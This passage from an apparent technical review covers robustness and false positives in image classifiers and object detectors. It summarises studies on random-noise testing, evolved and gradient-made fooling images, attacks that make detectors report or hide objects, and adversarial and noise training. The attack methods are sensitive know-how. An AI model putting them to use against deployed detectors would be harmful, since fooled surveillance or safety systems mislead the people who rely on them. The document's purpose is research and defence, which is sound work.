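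In practice, random tests often miss nearby mistakes. Sutton and colleagues could attack 94.2% of the images they gave to ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network. They then tried 2,000 random changes per image, up to ten times as long as the attack, and caused a mistake on only 2.5% of the attackable images. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 dimensions, so in the attack's direction it typically moves the image only about a fortieth of the way. For a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$ and random changes drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$, Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

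$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. They also give a case where random testing works. If typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, random changes keep crossing it with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Sampling can expose a detector this weak, but not one whose false positives are slightly further away.

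*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models under both random noise and attacks. The table shows three of its CIFAR-10 networks, which all have the same design. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column counts all test images.

| Training | Correct under uniform noise of up to 0.03 | Correct under uniform noise of up to 0.12 | Correct under a PGD attack |
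|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Photographs with uniform noise | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

All three networks seem reliable under weak noise. Stronger noise shows that the ordinary network is unreliable. It also makes the network trained on noise look much better than the ordinary one, even though the attack succeeds against both almost every time.

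Testers can estimate very low error rates without running trillions of trials. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews methods for this, including adaptive multilevel splitting. For a bird detector, the tester would keep the noise samples with the highest scores, make random variations of them, and repeat until some reach the detection threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each of twelve stages, the estimated rate is $10^{-12}$. This method could miss a small group of false positives if the samples near them don't score higher than other noise. A low rate would still not rule out a successful attack. Randomised smoothing uses noise to guarantee that changes to an input below a certain size won't alter the answer, but it replaces the model's original answer with an average over many noisy copies of the input.

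### Results for one kind of noise

A measured false-positive rate applies only to the noise used in the test. Linear detectors have a formula that gives the rate at other noise levels, but there is no general formula for deep networks. The type of noise matters as well as its strength. The ordinary network in the table was right 47.07% of the time under uniform noise of size 0.12, but only 30.60% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise of the same nominal size.

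Saving the images in a different format can change the result. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that had been trained on noisy photographs. On images with strong Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published noisy images, which had been compressed as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

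More recent work has the same limitation. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a quick measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given random change to its inputs, but not for the worst change. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added structured noise inside networks. Noise modelled on one kind of natural image change often made networks more robust to that change but transferred poorly to other kinds.

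Some users need only a low average error rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to withstand most changes instead of all, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. Such training may be enough for an ecologist whose camera produces one familiar kind of noise, provided the tests use noise from that camera.

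## Inputs made to set off a detector or to silence it

Camera noise is random, but an attacker can choose every pixel of an input. An attacker who wants a false positive looks for an image in the absent class with $s(x) \geq t$, and one who wants a miss looks for an image of a bird with $s(x) < t$.

### What each attacker may change

To cause a false positive in a bird detector, an attacker can start from noise, a blank image or a photograph of a chair and change it by any amount, as long as no bird appears. An attacker who wants a miss can also make some large changes, such as using an odd viewpoint or putting a branch across the bird, but people must still be able to recognise the bird, because "absent" is the right answer if it has been erased.

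Being able to choose the starting point also helps. Take a linear detector with $b = -5$ and $\|w\| = 1$, and noise images with $s = 1$. A typical noise image is at a distance of 5 from the nearest false positive, but the best of 1,000 noise images is usually only about 1.8 away. Someone who has to hide one particular bird in one particular photograph has no such choice. (If any picture of any bird will do, the attacker can sort through bird photographs in the same way.)

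Developers therefore have to prevent false positives over almost the whole space of images, but misses only over images of recognisable birds. Misses aren't necessarily easier to prevent overall, because answering "absent" by default reduces false positives but increases misses. The difference disappears when both attackers must start from a given photograph and can change it only by the same small amount.

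### How researchers made fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images" and made such images for LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet misread 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits, and AlexNet's top answer was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs.

Their main method imitated evolution:

1. Keep the best image found so far for each class.
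2. Pick one of these images at random and alter it at random.
3. Run the network on the altered image.
4. If the altered image scores higher for any class than the stored one, replace the stored one, then go back to step 2.

This search uses only the network's scores, so it works without access to the weights.

The researchers represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value was a separate number. The images started as uniform random noise, and each number initially had a 10% chance of changing in each generation, a chance that halved every 1,000 generations. In the indirect encoding, a small pattern-generating network took the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, and the search altered this network instead of the pixels. Because the network combined functions such as sine waves and Gaussian curves, its images tended to be symmetrical or repetitive. This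 encoding could produce recognisable pictures, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown by using such networks to breed them.

| Network under attack | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern-generating network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
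| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pattern-generating network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

When the search evolved each pixel separately, every run against LeNet took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static but scored at least 99.99% for each of the ten digits. AlexNet was harder to fool this way, although the search still found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of its 1,000 classes. The patterned images were much more effective against AlexNet. Their median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as its 86.7% median on real photographs that it classified correctly.

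Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the score for a chosen class. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added and produced images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, though the images were still mostly unrecognisable.

The evolved images for dogs and cats scored lower than most. ImageNet has many breeds of both, and the researchers suggested that AlexNet may have learned them better because it was trained on so many examples, or that it may have been hard to evolve an image that scored high for one breed but not for a similar one. The second effect would not protect a bird detector with its own presence output, because that output does not compete with other classes.

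Some of the patterned images shared features with their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and orange on blue for "starfish". Nguyen and colleagues thought that people would not name these objects without being told the class, but they did not report testing this with viewers. A few of the images look so much like their class that the network was arguably right about them.

#### Transfer to other networks

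An image evolved against one network often fools another. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then gave each network the images evolved against the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, and the two digit networks to 46.0%. Both networks in a pair gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the digit images.

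Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match the intended label 0.1% of the time. An attacker who can't query a detector could therefore make images with a substitute network and expect some of them to work.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that such transfer happens because networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this with altered digits that had fooled a deep network. When a simple linear model also misclassified one of these digits, it gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial-basis network when it misclassified one.

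Combining networks removed most of the chance false positives in Rowley and colleagues' face detector, but it helps much less against an attacker who can target the whole combination. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three ImageNet networks and evolved images against the average. After 4,000 generations, the images reached at least 90% confidence for 231 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve digit networks, and 91.1% of attacked digits still fooled the average. Even when they designed the attack against only one of the twelve, 87.9% fooled the average.

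### One step from a noise image

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a fooling image can be made in one step instead of thousands of generations. They drew a noise image and applied their gradient attack once to raise the score for a chosen class. They counted a success when the network gave that class a probability of at least one half. On their CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks and worked least often for airplanes, at 24.7%.

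An attacker can also try again with fresh noise. At a success rate of 24.7% per attempt, it takes about four attempts on average to get an "airplane", and the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is 94%.

The result for frogs is not surprising, because the network already reported a frog in nearly half of the noise images. The result for trucks is more informative, because the network had not reported a truck in any of 1,000 noise images, yet a single step from noise always made it report one. A tester who looked only at the false-positive rate on noise would have thought the truck output was safe.

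A linear detector shows how both results can be true, because the effects of the attacker's changes add up while those of random noise mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the detector's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, an attacker who changes each value by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can raise the score by about 4.4 times its standard deviation on noise images. A detector that fires on one noise image in 30,000 would then fire on about two thirds of them.

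Noise can thus be very close to an input that the detector labels "present", even when noise almost never gets that label by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report their step size, so their success rates do not show how close. They also expected the method to work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class may raise another class's score even more.

### The dispute over visible structure

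Nguyen and colleagues thought the patterns in their images showed what the networks had learned. Images evolved to look like a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for a 2 often had a horizontal bar in the lower half. Closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, produced similar images. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Real objects seldom have dozens of identical parts, so the researchers concluded that networks tend to respond to parts and textures rather than an object's overall shape.

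Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They thought the patterns came from the search method, which favoured regular images, and that patterned images were not especially likely to cause false positives.

On that last point the evidence supports Goodfellow and colleagues. One step from plain noise worked on CIFAR-10, and Nguyen and colleagues' own static images fooled the digit network with 99.99% confidence. The patterns still affected the networks, since removing parts of them lowered the scores. They also made the evolutionary search far more effective on ImageNet, where the patterned images reached a much higher median score in a quarter of the generations. Gradient ascent did not need a pattern-generating network there, so the directly encoded images may have scored low more because 196,608 separate numbers are hard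 to evolve than because of how AlexNet works. The two groups also set different standards. Goodfellow and colleagues asked for a probability of one half among ten classes, while Nguyen and colleagues aimed for near certainty among 1,000.

Developers therefore can't protect a bird detector just by filtering out suspiciously regular patterns. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the region a network accepts as "bird" may extend far beyond the real examples, so an image can lie deep inside it with or without a visible pattern.

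### Attacks on detectors that locate objects

A detector that draws boxes around objects scores many candidate boxes in each image, and it reports a bird if even one box scores above the threshold for birds. The chance of a false positive therefore grows with the number of boxes, as it did with the number of windows in Rowley and colleagues' face detector. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 boxes, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being wrongly reported as a bird. An image without birds then produces 0.1 false boxes on average. If the errors were independent, 9.5% of such images would contain at least one. In practice, overlapping boxes are often wrong together, so the errors are concentrated in fewer images.

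Because the detector scores many boxes, an attacker can make it report a bird that isn't there by raising the score of just one box, anywhere in the image, above the threshold. To hide a real bird, the attacker has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise report it. But one change to the image can lower many scores at once, because all the boxes rely on the same underlying network.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) call attacks that set off a detector fabrication attacks and those that silence it vanishing attacks. A third kind, mislabelling, makes the detector give an object the wrong label. If only birds are of interest, labelling a bird "cat" is a miss, and labelling a cat "bird" is a false positive.

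Fabrication attacks often target the detector's last stage, which normally keeps the best of several overlapping boxes and discards the rest. Some attacks shrink the boxes until they no longer overlap, so a huge number of false ones survive. Vanishing attacks may change the whole image slightly or place a visible pattern in it. Researchers have used patterned clothing to hide people from detectors, and patches to hide cars from detectors on drones.

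### How robust locating detectors are now

Researchers usually score these detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarises, for one kind of object, what fraction of the detector's reports are correct as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the objects. mAP is the mean of average precision over all kinds. In the studies below, a box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The best possible score is 100.

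*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes an early attempt at a defence. A standard detector scored 72.1 on unaltered photographs and between 0.0 and 6.6 under four attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 256. After adversarial training, it scored between 28.5 and 44.9 under attack, but its score on unaltered photographs fell to 48.0.

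In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built resistance into the network by constraining most of its layers so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. They did not train this version on any attacked images. The table compares it with a standard detector of the same basic design on three collections of images.

| Images | Detector | mAP, unaltered | mAP, fabrication | mAP, vanishing |
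|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 20 kinds of object | Standard | 78.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| | Constrained | 56.6 | 41.4 | 37.4 |
| Street scenes, 3 kinds of object | Standard | 79.8 | 21.1 | 32.7 |
| | Constrained | 76.8 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| Simulated landing approaches, runways only | Standard | 95.1 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| | Constrained | 94.8 | 45.8 | 47.7 |

The runway detector is the closest to a bird detector, because it looks for only one kind of object. The standard version was almost perfect on unaltered images and nearly useless under attack. The attacks were tiny, with a total length of at most 1, which is about a seventh of a brightness level per value when spread evenly over a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The constrained version did almost as well on unaltered images, but either attack still cut its score by about half.

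These scores do not establish whether fabrication or vanishing is easier. Fabrication did more damage to the standard detector in all three collections, though only slightly more in the first. Winter and colleagues tested an older set of attacks on YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and found that vanishing did more damage. Fabrication lowered mAP from 78.72 to 37.09, while vanishing lowered it to 17.22.

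Average precision may also be a poor measure of false positives for a bird detector, because a false box that scores lower than every correct box does not reduce it, even if the box passes the user's threshold. One fabrication attack, PhantomSponges, is designed to add objects while leaving the real detections in place, and it cut YOLOv3's mAP by only 16.0%. The tests also started from photographs with labelled objects and allowed only limited changes, so they don't measure how often an attacker could create a bird in an image with no objects, or in pure noise, where the attacker would have much more freedom.

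#### Newer designs

Winter and colleagues also tested whether attacks made against one detector work on others. The most effective attack they tested, OSFD, can make objects vanish, appear or change their labels. Images made with OSFD to attack YOLOv3 cut that detector's mAP by 91.3%. The same images cut mAP by 84.3% on YOLOX, a later detector, but by only 27.3% on DINO, a transformer-based detector.

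DINO may be less robust than its result suggests, because the researchers attacked it only with images made against other detectors. The most damaging images, which cut its mAP by 40.2%, were made against a detector that uses a smaller version of the same underlying network, so an attack made directly against DINO might well do more harm. A direct attack on DETR, an earlier transformer detector, reduced its mAP to 13.23, but the score recovered to 66.56 when the researchers resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

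#### Adversarial training in 2026

The same study retrained YOLOv3 on attacked photographs. The best mixtures combined attacks with different aims, such as 75% OSFD images and 25% images from a strong mislabelling attack. The table shows the effect of this mixture.

| Test images | mAP before retraining | mAP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 73.0 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 68.9 |
| Strong mislabelling attack | 18.1 | 64.8 |
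| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 67.4 |

These scores are much better than Zhang and Wang's, but the tests are not equivalent. Winter and colleagues appear to have designed the attacked test images to fool the original YOLOv3, not the retrained detector. An attacker who could study the retrained detector would probably find images that cause more errors. Lébé and colleagues attacked their retrained detectors directly, though with a different detector design and a different limit on changes to the images. Their best combination of adversarial training and constrained layers scored 61.2 on unaltered photographs, 36.2 under fabrication attacks and 34.7 under vanishing attacks.

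## Why training on particular noise generalises poorly

Adversarial training adds photographs altered to fool the model to the training set. A developer whose detector reports objects in random noise can similarly generate noise images, label them "absent" and retrain it. This can stop false positives on that kind of noise, but it seems to do little to prevent them on other inputs.

To put this more exactly, let $Q$ be the source of the noise images, for example independent Gaussian pixel values with a standard deviation of 1. Training on samples from $Q$ lowers the false-positive rate on that source,

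$$P_{x \sim Q}\big(s(x) \geq t\big).$$

Training on noise from a source $Q$ doesn't limit the false positive rate on a different source $Q'$, such as darker or stronger noise. It also doesn't guarantee that an attacker who starts from a sample of $Q$ will find no false positives nearby. The detector may still do well in both cases, but only if what it learned from $Q$ also works there.

### Networks retrained on noise images

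Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise images, meaning that it never gave any class a probability above one half. Its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. But the researchers could still produce false positives by applying their one-step attack to a noise image. They did not report how often this worked, so the result does not show whether the training made the attack any harder.

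As with the linear detector described earlier, a small deliberate change to every pixel can set off a detector that almost never fires on random noise. Random sampling almost never produces such an image, so the developers wouldn't come across one in training or testing.

Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a "random noise" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier to see whether it would help with ordinary photographs. They trained the network on 12 selections of photographs, with and without five noise images for every photograph. The noise slightly raised accuracy on new photographs in 11 of the 12 comparisons, for example from 70.81% to 71.05%. The networks misclassified at most about 5 in 10,000 photographs as noise, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 when trained on the largest selections.

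Adding a noise class barely reduces accuracy on photographs, partly because photographs and noise are so easy to tell apart. Fan and Yezzi tested only on photographs, so they did not measure how the networks would respond to a different kind of noise. Accuracy fell when they put Gaussian noise with many different averages, strengths and degrees of correlation into the one class. They suggest that such a mixture forms several separate clusters, which a network has trouble treating as a single region. Accuracy also fell when they used images of a single solid colour.

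### Networks retrained on fooling images

If random noise is too easy, developers could train on images that have actually fooled the network. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with the patterned fooling images they had evolved:

1. Train a network and evolve images that fool it.
2. Put these images into an extra "fooling images" class.
3. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.
4. Evolve images that fool the new network, and repeat.

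For handwritten digits, the extra class began with 6,000 fooling images and gained 1,000 in each further round. Half the images came from the first generation of the evolutionary search and half from the last. By the fifteenth network, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set. The search still found unrecognisable images that this network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

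For ImageNet, retraining on fooling images helped only when they far outnumbered the photographs in a typical class. With 9,000 fooling images added, compared with 1,300 photographs in a typical class, the network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. A low median does not rule out high scores for some classes.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the retrained ImageNet network on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, which were made by the same kind of pattern-generating network as the fooling images. The retrained network classified 45 of them as "fooling images", even though they were unlike the pictures it had trained on. It had learned to recognise this kind of generator's output, whether or not the images showed anything.

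This weakens the result in two ways. The new attack used the same generator as the old one, so the fall to 11.7% may not carry over to fooling images that someone makes by another method. A bird detector trained like this might also miss a perfectly clear picture of a bird that came from the generator. (Whether that counts as a miss depends on whether the developers accept drawn birds as birds.)

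It may also explain why retraining failed for digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator's images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. If so, the ImageNet network could learn to detect general signs that an image came from the generator, while the digit network had no signs that were as easy to detect. Neither network seems to have learned much more about what real objects look like.

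### Learning a cheap mark of the noise

Training only rewards a detector for getting the training examples right. If all the noise images share a simple property that bird photographs lack, the detector can learn to reject images with that property and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Roughness is one such property. In the early face detectors, it could separate noise from faces but not clouds from faces. Researchers often call relying on such a property a shortcut.

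Average brightness is an even simpler example. A linear detector for 784-pixel images with $b = 2$, $\|w\| = 1$ and weights that add up to $-8$ has an average score of $2 - 8\mu$ on noise with mean $\mu$.

| Uniform noise | Mean brightness | Average score | Standard deviation of score | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.29 | practically none |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.12 | more than 99.9% |

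If the developers train and test the detector only on the first kind of noise, it looks perfect. But it rejects that noise because the noise is fairly bright, and it accepts nearly all of the darker noise. Training doesn't penalise this as long as the rest of the template gives the right answers on photographs.

The PicBreeder test is the most direct evidence for a shortcut in these experiments, because it separates the generator's mark from the absence of an object. Fan and Yezzi's results are consistent with a shortcut but do not test for one. Developers could test for one with noise by giving a retrained detector images that contain both the suspected mark and a bird, and images that contain neither.

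### The thin shell

Samples from one noise source are also much more alike than they look. Suppose an image has $n$ values, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Its squared length is a sum of $n$ squares, with mean $ns^2$ and standard deviation $s^2\sqrt{2n}$. For large $n$, the length itself is therefore

$$\|x\| \approx s\sqrt{n} \pm \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The average length grows with the number of pixels, but the variation around it stays about the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $s = 1$ the noise images have a length of 55.4, give or take 0.7. They therefore lie in a thin shell centred on the plain grey image.

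Halving the standard deviation of the noise values reduces the length to 27.7. This is about 39 standard deviations below the average length of the training noise, so no training sample will ever be that short. Even a reduction from 1 to 0.9 shortens the noise by almost eight standard deviations. The same happens when the noise is limited to valid pixel values. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a distance of $16.0 \pm 0.13$ from mid-grey, and halving its contrast reduces that distance by about 62 standard deviations.

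A network could therefore get almost every noise example right with a rule such as "answer 'absent' if the length is between 52 and 59". Training did not constrain its answers for weaker or stronger noise, so they could be anything.

But a detector can still be right on noise for which training did not determine its answer. For example, a linear detector with a negative offset has fewer false positives on weaker noise, so halving the noise causes no problem, despite those 39 standard deviations.

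Distance from the training examples does not explain the failures by itself either. Two independent noise images with $s = 1$ are typically about 78 apart, whereas halving every value in a noise image moves it by less than 28. A new sample of the same noise is much further from a training image than a half-strength copy of that image would be. Networks can still classify new samples correctly, because these samples share with the training images the properties that the network learned to use. The shell makes it easy to find a rule that works for only one strength of noise, but whether a network learns such a rule depends on the network and its training.

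Developers can vary the strength of the noise during training so that the detector can't identify noise by a single length. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) recommends this for noisy photographs, on the grounds that networks memorise noise of one fixed strength and then generalise poorly to other noise. For noise images, varying the strength would fill the space between shells, but the detector could still use roughness or any other feature common to noise of all strengths.

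### Training on one distortion and testing on another

There is much more evidence about noisy photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted photographs from 16 categories and tested them on other distortions. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

The distortions included lower contrast, blurring, rotation and two kinds of noise. For uniform noise, the researchers converted the photograph to greyscale, reduced its contrast to 30% and added a random value to every pixel. For salt-and-pepper noise, they turned randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two kinds of noisy photograph look fairly similar to people.

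Networks trained on a single distortion did better than people on that distortion, often by a wide margin. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes made performance worse. Every network that had not trained on uniform noise was close to guessing on it, including the one trained on salt-and-pepper noise. Likewise, the network trained on uniform noise was close to guessing on salt-and-pepper noise.

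The researchers then trained one network on everything except uniform noise and another on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Each became accurate on the eight kinds of image it had trained on. On the noise left out, accuracy was only around 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. Training on many other distortions had therefore helped very little.

They also trained networks on uniform noise and one other distortion. These networks did better than the single-distortion networks, even on a few distortions they had not been trained on. But they had trained for twice as long, and longer training on uniform noise alone also helped, so the extra variety may not have been the cause.

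A network trained on one of the two noises fails on the other, possibly because they call for different methods. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched, so a network could learn to ignore black and white pixels and rely on the others. Uniform noise changes every pixel, so there are no clean ones to rely on. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation. They concluded that developers can't solve the problem by training on every distortion, because there is no limit to the number of possible distortions.

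*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) includes these networks, trained on one distortion or on a mixture, in a comparison with people. The 2026 results of Preble and colleagues, described earlier, support the same conclusion as those of Geirhos and colleagues.

### Noise training that did transfer

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much more favourable result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the photographs. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

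They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The table gives the percentage of photographs the network classified correctly, for all 15 kinds together and for some separately.

| Corruption | Before noise training | After noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 |
| Impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper) | 24 | 57 |
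| Glass blur | 27 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 |
| All 15 kinds | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| The 12 kinds that are not noise | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Accuracy improved on Gaussian noise, as expected, and also more than doubled on impulse noise. The other gains were smaller and uneven, with the largest for damage to fine detail, and accuracy on fog fell slightly. Accuracy on unaltered photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

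This seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, who found almost no transfer between uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far stronger noise. They also started from a trained network and kept half of the photographs clean, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch. Rusak and colleagues' own results were worse when they trained from scratch with Gaussian noise. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement, but neither study isolates them.

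Rusak and colleagues also increased the noise in each photograph until a network misclassified it, then recorded the length of the noise as a measure of how much was needed. They used Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and noise from a second network that had learned which distribution of pixel values did the most damage. Comparing the results gives a closer look at transfer between kinds of noise. The table gives the median lengths.

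| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise helped just as much against uniform noise. One would expect this from a network whose units add up many pixels, because a weighted sum of many independent random values depends almost entirely on their mean and standard deviation. Gaussian and uniform noise of the same strength therefore have nearly the same effect.

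The training also doubled the length of learned noise the network could tolerate, but learned noise remained more than twice as effective as Gaussian noise. The biggest improvement came from training the classifier and the noise-making network together, so that the noise kept changing as the classifier adapted. Rusak and colleagues kept samples of earlier noise in the training set to stop the classifier from forgetting how to handle it. Without these samples, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

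Noise training also gave a little protection against deliberate attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel value by 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, noise training raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 58.5%, although it was less accurate on clean photographs. Random noise protects less because its effects on a weighted sum mostly cancel, while adversarial training uses only the changes that most increase the network's error.

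#### One strength or many

Rusak and colleagues also tried drawing the noise strength at random from five values between 0.08 and 0.38, the same strengths as the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Compared with a single strength of 0.5, this raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 58% to 67% and on impulse noise from 57% to 64%, in line with the advice in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization* to vary the strength. The comparison on Gaussian noise favours the mixture, because its strengths were taken from the test. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the mixture lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 45.2%.

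### How similar the training and test distortions are

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers a way to predict when such training will transfer. It measures how similarly two distortions affect a network, even if their formulas look quite different.

Let $\hat f(x)$ be the features that a network computes for an image $x$ in its last hidden layer. The effect of a distortion $t$ is the average change it causes in these features,

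$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

To compare a training method with a test corruption, the researchers drew 100,000 distortions from the training method and found the one whose effect was closest to the corruption's average effect. They call the distance between these two effects the minimal sample distance. They used the closest distortion instead of the average of all the samples because a network may need only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

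They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance was associated with fewer errors (rank correlation above 0.6). Some matches were not obvious. For example, solarising images helped with impulse noise, perhaps because both create bright pixels.

If similarity matters this much, methods that do well on ImageNet-C may do so partly because their training images resemble its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second test from ten corruptions as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. They chose the strengths of the corruptions so that an ordinarily trained network performed about equally well on both tests.

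| Training method | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Learned noise, from Rusak and colleagues | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| AugMix (mixtures of common image changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian comes from *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which presents it as a way to gain robustness without losing accuracy. On ImageNet-C it made 8.8 percentage points fewer errors than ordinary training, but on the dissimilar corruptions the advantage was only 1.1 points. The advantage of the learned noise shrank from 9.3 points to 3.8. It greatly reduced errors on one new kind of noise, from 68.6% to 35.8%, while errors on a checkerboard pattern rose from 49.4% to 56.9%. (Mintun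 and colleagues tested the network that Rusak and colleagues had released, whose training settings differed from those of the ordinary network.)

Networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent drop in accuracy. For example, a vision transformer had an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new corruptions. This makes it less likely that the new test was simply harder.

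These results explain why both sides have real evidence. Noise training transfers to corruptions that affect the network in a similar way, including some that are not noise, but much less to others. Adding dissimilar distortions to the training set usually does little harm as long as the set also includes the relevant one, so Mintun and colleagues recommend broad mixtures. But developers can compute the distance only for corruptions they have thought of.

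### Why the label on the noise matters

Rusak and colleagues trained on noisy photographs, while Goodfellow and colleagues and Fan and Yezzi trained on images of pure noise. The two kinds of training reward different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results.

When developers add noise to photographs of every class, the detector can't use the noise to tell the classes apart. A grainy photograph may show a bird or an empty branch, so the detector has to find features of the bird that are still visible through the grain. Those features may also survive pixelation or blur, which would explain why the training transfers.

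When developers add noise images to the absent class, the noise alone is enough to determine the right answer. The detector can reject anything with that noise's characteristic patterns without learning more about birds. Retraining on fooling images has the same weakness, since every image with the generator's characteristic patterns belongs to one class.

Rusak and colleagues tested only on images that contained an object, so their tests do not measure how often a network reports an object in pure noise. The gains they report are therefore no evidence that training on noise images labelled "absent" protects against other noise images. For the same reason, the failures that Geirhos and colleagues found do not prove that a detector trained on uniform noise images would report an object in salt-and-pepper noise images. Direct evidence about noise images is scarcer and consists mainly of one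 successful attack, reported without a success rate, and Nguyen and colleagues' retraining experiments. None of it measures the false-positive rate on a second kind of random noise.

Even the studies of noisy photographs have partly conflicting results. Training on Gaussian noise transferred well to impulse noise in one study, but training on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise hardly transferred in another. Differences in noise strength may explain this, but testing that would require repeating both experiments with the same network and training method.

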